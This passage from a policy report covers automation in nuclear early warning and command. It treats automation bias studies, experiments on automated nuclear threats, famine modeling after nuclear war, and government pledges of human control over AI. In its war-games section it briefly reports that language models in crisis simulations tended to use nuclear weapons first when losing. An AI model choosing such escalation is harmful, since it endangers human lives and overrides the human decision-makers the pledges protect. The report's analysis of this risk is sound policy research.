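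The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot, but acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require the system's largely automatic design. Nuclear warning involves the same conflict between checking an alarm and responding quickly.

People can also wrongly distrust a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Researchers call the tendency to reject good advice from a machine "algorithm aversion". A person in the loop is useful only if he can tell when the machine is wrong, and distrusting it in general would not help him do that.

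### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Accidents cannot show what the same crew would have done with different advice, so researchers have turned to experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

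After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds with partly or fully hidden features and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

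Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after advice from an algorithm depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In their view, people with no background distrust the algorithm, those with a little trust it too readily, and those with a lot know when to question it.

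The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are only a few percentage points and few people scored at the top of the scale. Of 9,016 participants, 25 answered both of the questions about AI correctly. Switching was also not necessarily an error, because the advice was right about half the time. The results show who was more easily influenced, which only partly answers who could catch a mistake.

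The time limits in the experiment were even shorter than those in a real alert, but nobody would die if a participant was wrong. The participants also had no experience with the adviser, whereas a warning officer may have watched the same system for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. NORAD's frequent conferences on possible threats gave its officers regular practice in doubting their screens. A better machine would produce fewer false alarms, but the officers might then be less prepared to recognize one.

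### Did military training help?

The best newer evidence comes from the experiment by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025, they gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where a careful person could always work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of civilians would follow it, after adjusting for skill at the task and other differences. The cadets switched their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while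 testing made almost no difference to the civilians.

The two groups looked equally prone to algorithm aversion, failing to switch to correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received an algorithm's advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. If so, it counts agreement with the algorithm as rejection of its advice.

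Kahn and colleagues do not claim that training caused the cadets' better results. West Point selects its students, and these cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They were also better at the task from the start, answering 77 percent correctly during practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent, although the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

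The experiment is encouraging because it suggests that automation bias is not a fixed human weakness. But the cadets were not experienced warning officers, and they still accepted wrong advice about one time in 12. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, which is how automation bias might lead them to miss a real attack. The Patriot cases show that military training can make automation bias worse if it teaches crews to trust the system.

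### How people respond to an automated nuclear threat

Automation could also affect a crisis by changing how people react to an enemy's threats. In theory, a leader can make a nuclear threat more believable by giving up the ability to cancel it. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this in three experiments in Britain.

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an artificial intelligence system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

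The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Half read one version and half read the other. The second, in February 2024, involved about 1,060 people and left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat under Putin's control.

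| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.6 points) |
| Support for using missiles or strike aircraft anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

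The public found the automated threat more credible in both experiments, but the MPs put the chance that Russia would follow through at about 39 percent for both threats. Yet fewer of them were willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimate when a computer was in control, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Either could be true, but the nine-point difference amounts to only about ten people in a group of 117, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

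In a summary for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". Only the 2023 experiment supports both claims, and its wording drew the sharpest contrast between the computer and Putin. The experiments with the MPs and the public in 2024 each support at most one.

In an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz also report how the MPs responded to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, the MPs' opposition to using missiles or aircraft was 0.39 points higher after an explicit threat under Putin's control than after the vague warning, and automating the threat raised it by another 0.18. A leader who wanted to frighten these MPs would have gained more from stating the threat clearly than from automating it.

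The public expected more accidents from an automated system, but the MPs did not. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching such a system on. The survey measured beliefs, so it cannot show how often a real system would fail. Experts in a separate survey that Schwartz and Horowitz cite were closer to the public's view. A large majority of the 85 experts thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

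The experiments are better evidence of why a government might be tempted to automate than of how a target would behave in a real crisis. The participants faced no danger and had no advisers to consult, and an MP does not decide how Britain responds to a nuclear threat. The participants also knew for certain that the system was on, whereas a real government would rely on incomplete intelligence. That uncertainty might weaken the threat, or it might frighten the target more.

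The scenario also leaves out the risk to Russia of a mistaken launch. The imaginary system would launch on a report from early-warning sensors, which have raised false alarms before. Russia would have to accept this risk for as long as the system stayed on, in return for an advantage that did not appear consistently even in the experiments.

### Crises played by people and by language models

War games let researchers study a longer sequence of decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series run by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, whose players included military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Players risk nothing, so these percentages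 are poor estimates of what real leaders would do. But the games show that an enemy may interfere with the command system when officers most need to trust it, a danger that experiments on automation bias leave out.

Researchers have recently run similar crises with large language models, general AI systems that produce text, in place of the human players. In simulations described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defense institute RUSI, the models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a conventional war, and often kept the attacks limited. A discussion in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* starts from the view that AI systems are "more trigger-happy than humans" in war games. Both could be right, since a model might use nuclear weapons readily but in small numbers. These simulations have little bearing on a narrow warning system, which sorts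 heat signals and radar tracks to establish whether missiles are in the air and has no strategy for winning a war. A language model in a simulation receives a written account of the crisis and chooses what to do next. The false missile counts of June 1980 came from a failed chip, which made no judgment about the Soviet Union. The simulations would be more relevant if a government asked a general model to advise its leaders during an alert.

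## What simulations say about the effects of a nuclear war

A warning system can do no damage on its own, so the harm from a false alarm depends on how many nuclear weapons a government fires in response, how many the other side fires back, and what the explosions do to cities, the climate and the food supply.

### Which warheads a false alarm could launch

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists. The world had about 70,300 in 1986. About a fifth of today's warheads are retired and waiting to be dismantled. The other 9,745 are in military stockpiles, which have begun to grow again.

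Only some nuclear warheads could be launched within minutes of a false alarm. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that governments have deployed about 4,012 warheads with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert are Russian or American, and France and Britain have most or all of the rest. India and Pakistan store almost all their warheads away from their missiles, so a false alarm there would leave more time to discover the mistake. China also stores most of its warheads, but it may have deployed as many as 34, and it is developing an early-warning system.

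The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, describes four sizes of war for modelers to study: a single detonation, a regional war with 150 warheads, an exchange of 400, and a war between major powers with 2,000. Enough warheads are now on high alert for the largest of these. A false alarm need not lead to a war of that size, since a leader might fire only a few missiles or the other side might hold back. But a leader who believes that hundreds of missiles are coming has plans ready for a large strike, and the other country's warning system would then detect a real attack.

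### From a burning city to a failed harvest

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can start fires kilometers away. The blast wave that follows may blow out some flames, but it also leaves smoldering rubble and starts new fires. If there is enough to burn and the weather is favorable, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire in which a strong column of hot air carries smoke upward.

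The effect on the climate depends mostly on how high the soot rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and snow remove it within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometers up, has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot there can last for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles and the air around them, which lifts them higher.

Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, spread around the world and stayed for months. These observations support the theory that soot from a nuclear war would rise and spread in the same way, but the wildfires produced at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the smallest war simulated in the main famine study produces 5 million tonnes.

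Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Crops then ripen late or die of cold, and famine follows if people cannot replace the lost food from stockpiles, imports or other sources.

### Famine in six simulated wars

The best-known estimate of that famine comes from Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), who combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries. They assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second. The table gives their results for a scenario in which international food trade stops and people eat half of the grain that normally feeds livestock. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.

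| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | Change in food calories worldwide | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +13.5% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −5.7% | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17.4% | 1.4 billion |
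| India and Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28.1% | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −36.7% | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, with attacks on China | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77.1% | 5.3 billion |

The last column is out of 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries studied. In the smallest war, the average temperature over farmland falls by as much as 1.5°C, and production of the main crops falls by 7 percent over the first five years. Even that would be the largest drop since records began in 1961. In the largest war, the temperature over farmland falls by almost 15°C and crop production by about 90 percent. Fishing could not make up the difference, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories.

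In the first row of the table, people have more food than before the war, yet 255 million have none. The extra food is grain that would have gone to animals, and countries that rely on imports cannot buy it. Xia and colleagues calculated that stopping trade without a war would leave about 5 percent of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food. The deaths in the smallest war therefore come mainly from the assumption that trade stops, much less from the cold.

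In the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared the food equally across the world. In the largest war, sharing could not prevent mass starvation, because an equal share of the remaining food would give each person less than half of the 1,911 calories a day that Xia and colleagues took as the minimum.

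The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Xia and colleagues left out greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods such as seaweed, which could save lives. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and damage to crops from ultraviolet light. For every war except the smallest, they relied on a single run of one climate model.

The largest simulated war is also bigger than any that a false alarm could immediately cause. It uses 4,400 warheads, about twice the number on high alert and more than all nine countries have deployed. But halving the number of warheads would not necessarily halve the soot. In the table, 500 weapons produce 47 million tonnes of soot, and almost nine times as many produce only about three times as much. The wars involve different countries, but this suggests that the amount of soot depends more on what burns than on the number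 of warheads. An attack on cities with 2,000 warheads might still starve billions of people, though far less would burn if the same number were aimed at remote missile silos.

In the smallest war, each of the 100 bombs would, on average, kill 270,000 people directly and produce 50,000 tonnes of soot. The soot from one bomb would be only a few times the amount from the recent wildfires, which caused no famine. A single missile could help to end civilization only by starting a larger war.

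Research since 2022 has examined some of the damage that Xia and colleagues left out. Soot and nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports simulations by Zhihong Zhuo and her team in which a fairly small war between those two countries damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger American-Russian war. Zhuo presented the results at a conference in May.

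*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a regional war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Exposure raises a person's risk for life, so deaths would continue for about a century. This toll is small compared with the famine estimates. Ultraviolet damage to crops and sea life could matter more, but it is harder to estimate.

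### Would the soot rise high enough?

Researchers largely agree about how millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would affect the climate, but they disagree about whether burning cities would send that much soot so high.

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the same war as the first row of the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. They worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke, whereas earlier researchers had estimated the amount of soot and started their climate simulations with it already high in the atmosphere.

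The team's simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the earlier estimate of 5 million. But the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometers, where the weather soon removed it. The effects on surface temperature were much smaller than in earlier studies and lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team placed 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometers, their results resembled the earlier ones. The disagreement therefore comes from the fire simulations, not the climate models. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison of the two groups' work, reaches the same conclusion.

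Alan Robock, who co-authored the famine study, published four objections with other researchers. The Los Alamos team answered them in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019).

| Objection to the Los Alamos simulation | Reply |
|---|---|
| The city contained too little fuel | New simulations covered a range of fuel loads |
| The wind was too strong | At 2.4 meters per second, it was below the firestorm threshold |
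| The simulation left out the heat that forming clouds release | This needs more research |
| The simulation was too short | Most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes early in the fire |

The objection about clouds is the most serious. When moist air rises, its water vapor condenses and releases heat, which makes the air rise further. Researchers later simulated firestorm smoke with and without moisture. They found that the smoke rose much higher with moisture, and they warned against leaving moisture out of such simulations. This is a strong reason to doubt the Los Alamos finding wherever a firestorm forms.

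However, the Los Alamos team agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, and argued that one was unlikely in the concrete city centers of India and Pakistan. If they are right, leaving out moisture may have mattered less. They had also assumed that all the burned fuel turned into soot, which would overstate the amount of soot.

The main unanswered question is how a modern city would burn after a nuclear explosion. Old urban fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire safety have changed. The Los Alamos study covers only 100 small weapons, so it is weak evidence that a war with thousands of larger ones would not harm the climate.

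In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), Andrew Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have long mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting their interests, because a first strike looks less attractive if its smoke would starve the country that launched it. He accepts that neither side has been politically neutral. Such motives are a good reason to check everyone's assumptions, but they aren't evidence about how high smoke rises.

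### What the official reviews have settled

The National Academies judged that scientists understand the climate relatively well, but fires, ecosystems and societies much less well. They did not run their own simulations or decide between the existing ones. Their study did not cover radioactive fallout.

Uncertainty builds up from one step of a simulation to the next. If four steps, such as fuel, soot, lofting and crop losses, are each uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the final result is uncertain by a factor of about four. If all the errors run in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16.

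The National Academies recommended that several research groups run their models with the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists do when studying global warming. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* had already made a start by linking a detailed smoke model to a global climate model. But no federal agency has developed a research program, according to *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by Brian Toon, a leading nuclear winter researcher.

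The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel in December 2024 to study the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The Japan Times reports that the panel has 21 experts. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and other groups in New York in April 2026. The panel had another session scheduled in Geneva that September.

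The panel will submit its report in 2027, so it has not yet settled any of these disputes. At its first meeting, before it had made any findings, its co-deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, said he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race".

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending civilization. It could also bring down states, trade and food supplies over most of the world, which would end civilization even if some people survived.

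The famine models estimate how many people would die. Xia and colleagues' figures imply that about 1.4 billion people, roughly the world's population in the 1870s, could be fed even after the largest war they modeled. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people, but Australia and New Zealand would do much better because they would stay warm enough to grow wheat.

Lay (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity* that a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* considers it possible that nuclear conflict could cause human extinction by 2100. According to the announcement for Toon's lecture, deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach the population of the planet. The famine results do not rule out extinction, but something the models omit would also have to kill the survivors in the least affected countries.

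Numerical estimates of whether civilization would recover are rare. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century at about 1 in 1,000. This figure is his personal judgment, not the output of a simulation. It covers extinction and permanent collapse, but not a collapse that lasted for generations and then ended, which is presumably more likely and would still count as the end of civilization in this report.

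Australia and New Zealand are the obvious places where recovery might begin, but having enough wheat would not guarantee stable government. Xia and colleagues expected hungry refugees to arrive from other countries, and both countries would lose trading partners that supply fuel, machinery and medicines. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that the effects of even a limited nuclear exchange could spread from one system to another, with food prices soaring and water and power failing just when people most needed their governments. Researchers have studied these effects much less than blast or climate.

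No simulation can yet settle whether institutions would survive, partly because modelers have to assume how institutions behave before they can calculate the deaths. Xia and colleagues assumed that cooperation between countries would collapse to the point that international trade in food stopped completely, but that each country would distribute its food so as to keep as many people alive as possible. In the largest war, most governments would then have to give enough food to a minority and none to everyone else, which only a remarkably strong government could do. If governments could not, people might fight over the food or divide it into shares too small to live on, and more of them would die than the table shows. Fewer might die if some trade continued.

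Modelers also have no good historical case for testing a prediction of collapse. They can compare simulated soot with wildfire smoke, and simulated cooling with the effects of volcanic eruptions. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, cold weather ruined crops as far away as New England. Some places suffered severe famine and political unrest, but states and trade survived over most of the world. However, the cooling was smaller than in any of the six simulated wars, and a nuclear war could also destroy the capitals, ports and power stations of countries that had to cope with the cold.

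## What governments automate today and what they promise

The United States, Russia and China are replacing or adding to their missile-attack warning networks. None lets outsiders examine its command system, so the public evidence comes mostly from what they tell their legislatures, publish as doctrine or report about one another.

### Three warning networks

The main American warning satellites form the Space-Based Infrared System. The sixth of its geosynchronous satellites, which each stay over the same part of the Earth, was launched in August 2022. Sensors on other satellites cover the far north. The Space Force planned to launch the first of the system's successors in 2025 but later delayed the launch to 2026.

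These satellites see a missile best in the first few minutes of its flight, while its engines are burning. The Pentagon also wants satellites in low orbit that can track the cooler missile after the engines stop, and it launched the first trial models in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered faster work on such sensors as part of a missile defense plan, later named Golden Dome. Congress gave the plan about $25 billion that July.

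Low-orbit satellites could give a president more information about a Russian attack during the first ten minutes, before radars can detect it. But they detect heat, as the warning satellites in higher orbits do. If officers began to accept agreement between two infrared sensors as confirmation, they would gain time but lose part of the protection of dual phenomenology, especially if the same software processed both sets of data.

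Russia had no working warning satellites for much of 2015, after the last of the Soviet-designed ones failed. Between November 2015 and November 2022 it launched six Tundra satellites, a new type. The first seems to have stopped working within a few years, and Russia does not publish the condition of the others. Russia's newer ground radars, the Voronezh series, cover most approaches to the country and probably matter more than the satellites. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged one of these radars at Armavir, in the south.

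The strike on Armavir was dangerous partly because of Russia's published nuclear doctrine. Since June 2020, the doctrine has listed conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia or its allies, which makes launch on warning a declared option. Another is an attack on sites that Russia needs for a nuclear response. A revision in November 2024 kept both conditions. The doctrine does not commit Russia to fire in either case, and nobody reported a change in Russia's nuclear readiness after the strike.

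China has traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. In its December 2024 report to Congress on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said China was moving towards "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch after detecting an attack but before the first warhead exploded. The Pentagon's report a year later said that Chinese infrared satellites could reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center in three or four minutes. Large ground radars could then confirm the detection. President Putin announced in October 2019 that Russia was helping China with early warning.

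These are judgments about a rival from an American department that uses them to justify its budget. China has not published a policy of launching on warning, and it still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. An early warning counterstrike is compatible with that promise if the warning is true, but if China launched after a false alarm, it would unknowingly be using nuclear weapons first.

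| Function | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Judging whether they are an attack | Computers analyze the data, and officers assess it | Probably similar, though some warnings may reach the top without an officer's confirmation | Not public |
| Deciding to retaliate | The president | The leadership, or possibly Perimeter in its automatic mode | The top leadership, as far as outsiders know |
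| Transmitting the order | Computers and radio links send it, and crews carry it out | Partly automatic, since a command rocket can launch a silo missile directly | Not public |

The American column is based on published procedures and decades of records, while the Russian column relies heavily on former officers' testimony. A blank in the Chinese column is not evidence that people, rather than machines, do that work in China.

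### Machine learning in warning and command

Warning computers have traditionally followed rules that programmers wrote, for example by comparing a heat signal with stored signatures of earlier launches. In machine learning, software derives its own rules from many examples. It can detect patterns that no programmer would think to specify, but even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result.

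American commanders have said they want to use artificial intelligence. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that it would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". He took the same position in written testimony to Congress in March 2025, describing the technology as a way to speed up human decisions.

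In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of modernizing U.S. nuclear command, communications and early warning at more than $70 billion over ten years. It did not separate spending on machine learning from spending on the satellites, aircraft and radios that account for much of that sum. Russia and China publish even less, so outsiders cannot tell which of the three countries has automated the most.

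The case for machine learning is that it could give warning officers more time and certainty. Software that was better at telling a missile plume from sunlight on clouds would raise fewer false alarms. It could also compare data from many sensors while an officer was still reading the first report. Even some critics accept this. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports on a forum in New York on 29 November at which Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, acknowledged that artificial intelligence could process large amounts of data quickly and identify threats more accurately.

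Fausto also warned that the same speed could leave people less time to deliberate. Faster analysis gives a leader no extra time if commanders respond by expecting a faster decision or by adopting a plan that depends on one.

Machine learning could also save only a little time. Satellites already detect a launch almost at once, and no software can make a radar detect a missile that is still below its horizon. Faster analysis after each detection might save a minute or two, which is valuable when a president has fewer than ten, but it would not remove the wait for independent confirmation.

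Better discrimination between real launches and false alarms would help more, but it wouldn't make a satellite warning reliable by itself. In the earlier example, a warning from the satellites alone is about a thousand times as likely to be false as true. If machine learning cut their false alarms to a tenth, a warning would still be about a hundred times as likely to be false as true.

The main objection is that no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack that the software could be trained on. Developers can use thousands of recorded test flights and space launches, but they would have to simulate an attack, and the software would learn their assumptions about how one would look. An enemy would also have good reason to make a real attack look different, by using decoys, jamming or a new kind of weapon.

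A harmless event can also be unfamiliar to a warning system. In 1983 the Soviet computer gave its highest reliability rating to what was probably reflected sunlight, because it had no rule for that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. A machine-learning system might have recognized the reflection if its training data had contained similar ones. Otherwise, it could have raised the same false alarm with equally high confidence, and the crew would have had even less idea why.

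Officers may also trust a better system too much, as research on automation bias suggests. The harm any of these weaknesses could do depends on what the software is used for. A program that monitored the communications equipment for faults could have caught the corrupted messages of June 1980, and an error in it would mostly waste a technician's time. A program that summarized all the sensor data for a president would be much more dangerous, because he would have no practical way to check the summary against the data.

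### Promises of human control

Britain, France, the United States and China have all publicly committed to human control, but in different words. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command, quotes the French and British policy and the statement Presidents Biden and Xi made after meeting on 16 November 2024.

| Date | Who | Commitment | Functions it clearly covers |
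|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Deciding |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Judging, deciding and carrying out the order |
| October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Judging, deciding and carrying out the order |
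| November 2024 | United States and China | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Deciding |
| December 2024 | United States, in law | Artificial intelligence should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order |

The most important difference between the two promises is the word "informing," which the three Western governments used in a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It extends their promise to the people and machines a leader relies on to know whether an attack is under way. The American-Chinese statement has no equivalent word, so China could automate all of its warning assessment and still keep its promise, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

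China may have agreed only because the wording was narrower. At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including that of the United States, endorsed a document that repeated the longer formula. China did not endorse it, but it may have objected to one of the many other military uses of artificial intelligence that the document covered. Two months later Xi accepted the shorter version.

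The United States has also been somewhat inconsistent. In February 2023 it included the longer formula in a proposed international declaration on military artificial intelligence, but removed it from the version that other governments were invited to join that November. The policy itself remained in force.

Congress has not gone as far as some of its members wanted. A bill introduced in April 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It expired without a vote. The provision that Congress did pass, in the defense act for the 2025 fiscal year, is a statement of policy. It says, among other things, that artificial intelligence should not weaken the checks crews use to confirm that an order is genuine. It sets no penalty and cuts off no funds,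 but it is harder to reverse than the October 2022 posture review, which any later administration can replace.

Russia is not among the four countries whose statements the General Assembly quoted. It has long said that its leaders control its nuclear weapons, but that claim concerns who has authority, and Perimeter is meant for use when those leaders are dead.

### Why nuclear states voted no

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, proposed by Mexico, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution is not binding, but in it the Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems". The Assembly also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions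 on the use of nuclear weapons".

No nuclear-armed state voted in favor, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. The committee that first considered the text voted 115 to 8 for it, with 44 abstentions. The opponents there included the United States, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea, as well as Argentina and Burundi, which have no nuclear weapons. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists most of them. China, India and Pakistan appear to have abstained.

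France and the United States both voted against a resolution that quotes French policy with approval and also quotes the US agreement with China. The resolution contains much else that a nuclear state might reject, so the votes do not show that either country wants a machine to launch its missiles.

The Assembly's demand covers the whole command and communications system, which already includes a lot of automatic equipment, while the American-Chinese statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government might support human control of a launch but not want the Assembly to make demands about every computer involved in the steps before it. The resolution also opens with the claim that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war, which states that rely on deterrence seldom accept. Publishing how human control works could help an enemy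 find weaknesses, although the Assembly asked only for voluntary disclosure "without prejudice to national security".

The United States gave its clearest explanation when it opposed a broader resolution on military artificial intelligence. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear that this resolution would start the world towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation had supported a similar resolution in 2024, before President Trump returned to office. The same objection probably played some part in the American vote on the nuclear resolution, but it cannot explain the French vote. The broader resolution received 167 votes in favor and only five against, from Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States. France was not among the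 opponents or the five states that abstained, which suggests that it objected to the nuclear text in particular.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute Observer Research Foundation, calls the nuclear resolution a cautious step, limited by rivalry between the major powers and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. RSIS gives the resolution more credit for giving governments a place to keep discussing the subject. Both are right about the text, but a forum is of limited use while the states that own the systems vote against the resolution's terms.

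### Talks in 2026

The broader resolution led to a meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, it was the first United Nations meeting on military artificial intelligence and its effects on international security. Participants exchanged views informally and did not negotiate.

The General Assembly had also put nuclear command on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. Mexico continued its campaign. Luna (2026) reports in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* that on 3 November the foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, described the initiative as a way to ensure that people always decide whether to use weapons of mass destruction. That aim is narrower than the resolution and closer to what Biden and Xi had already accepted.

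The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York in spring 2026 was the obvious place to press the treaty's five nuclear states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) about artificial intelligence in nuclear systems. It apparently led to no continuing work among them on the subject. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to a different conference more than six months later, the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, was still asking governments to demand that the five "launch technical talks on operational best practices" for this use of AI and report regularly on their progress.

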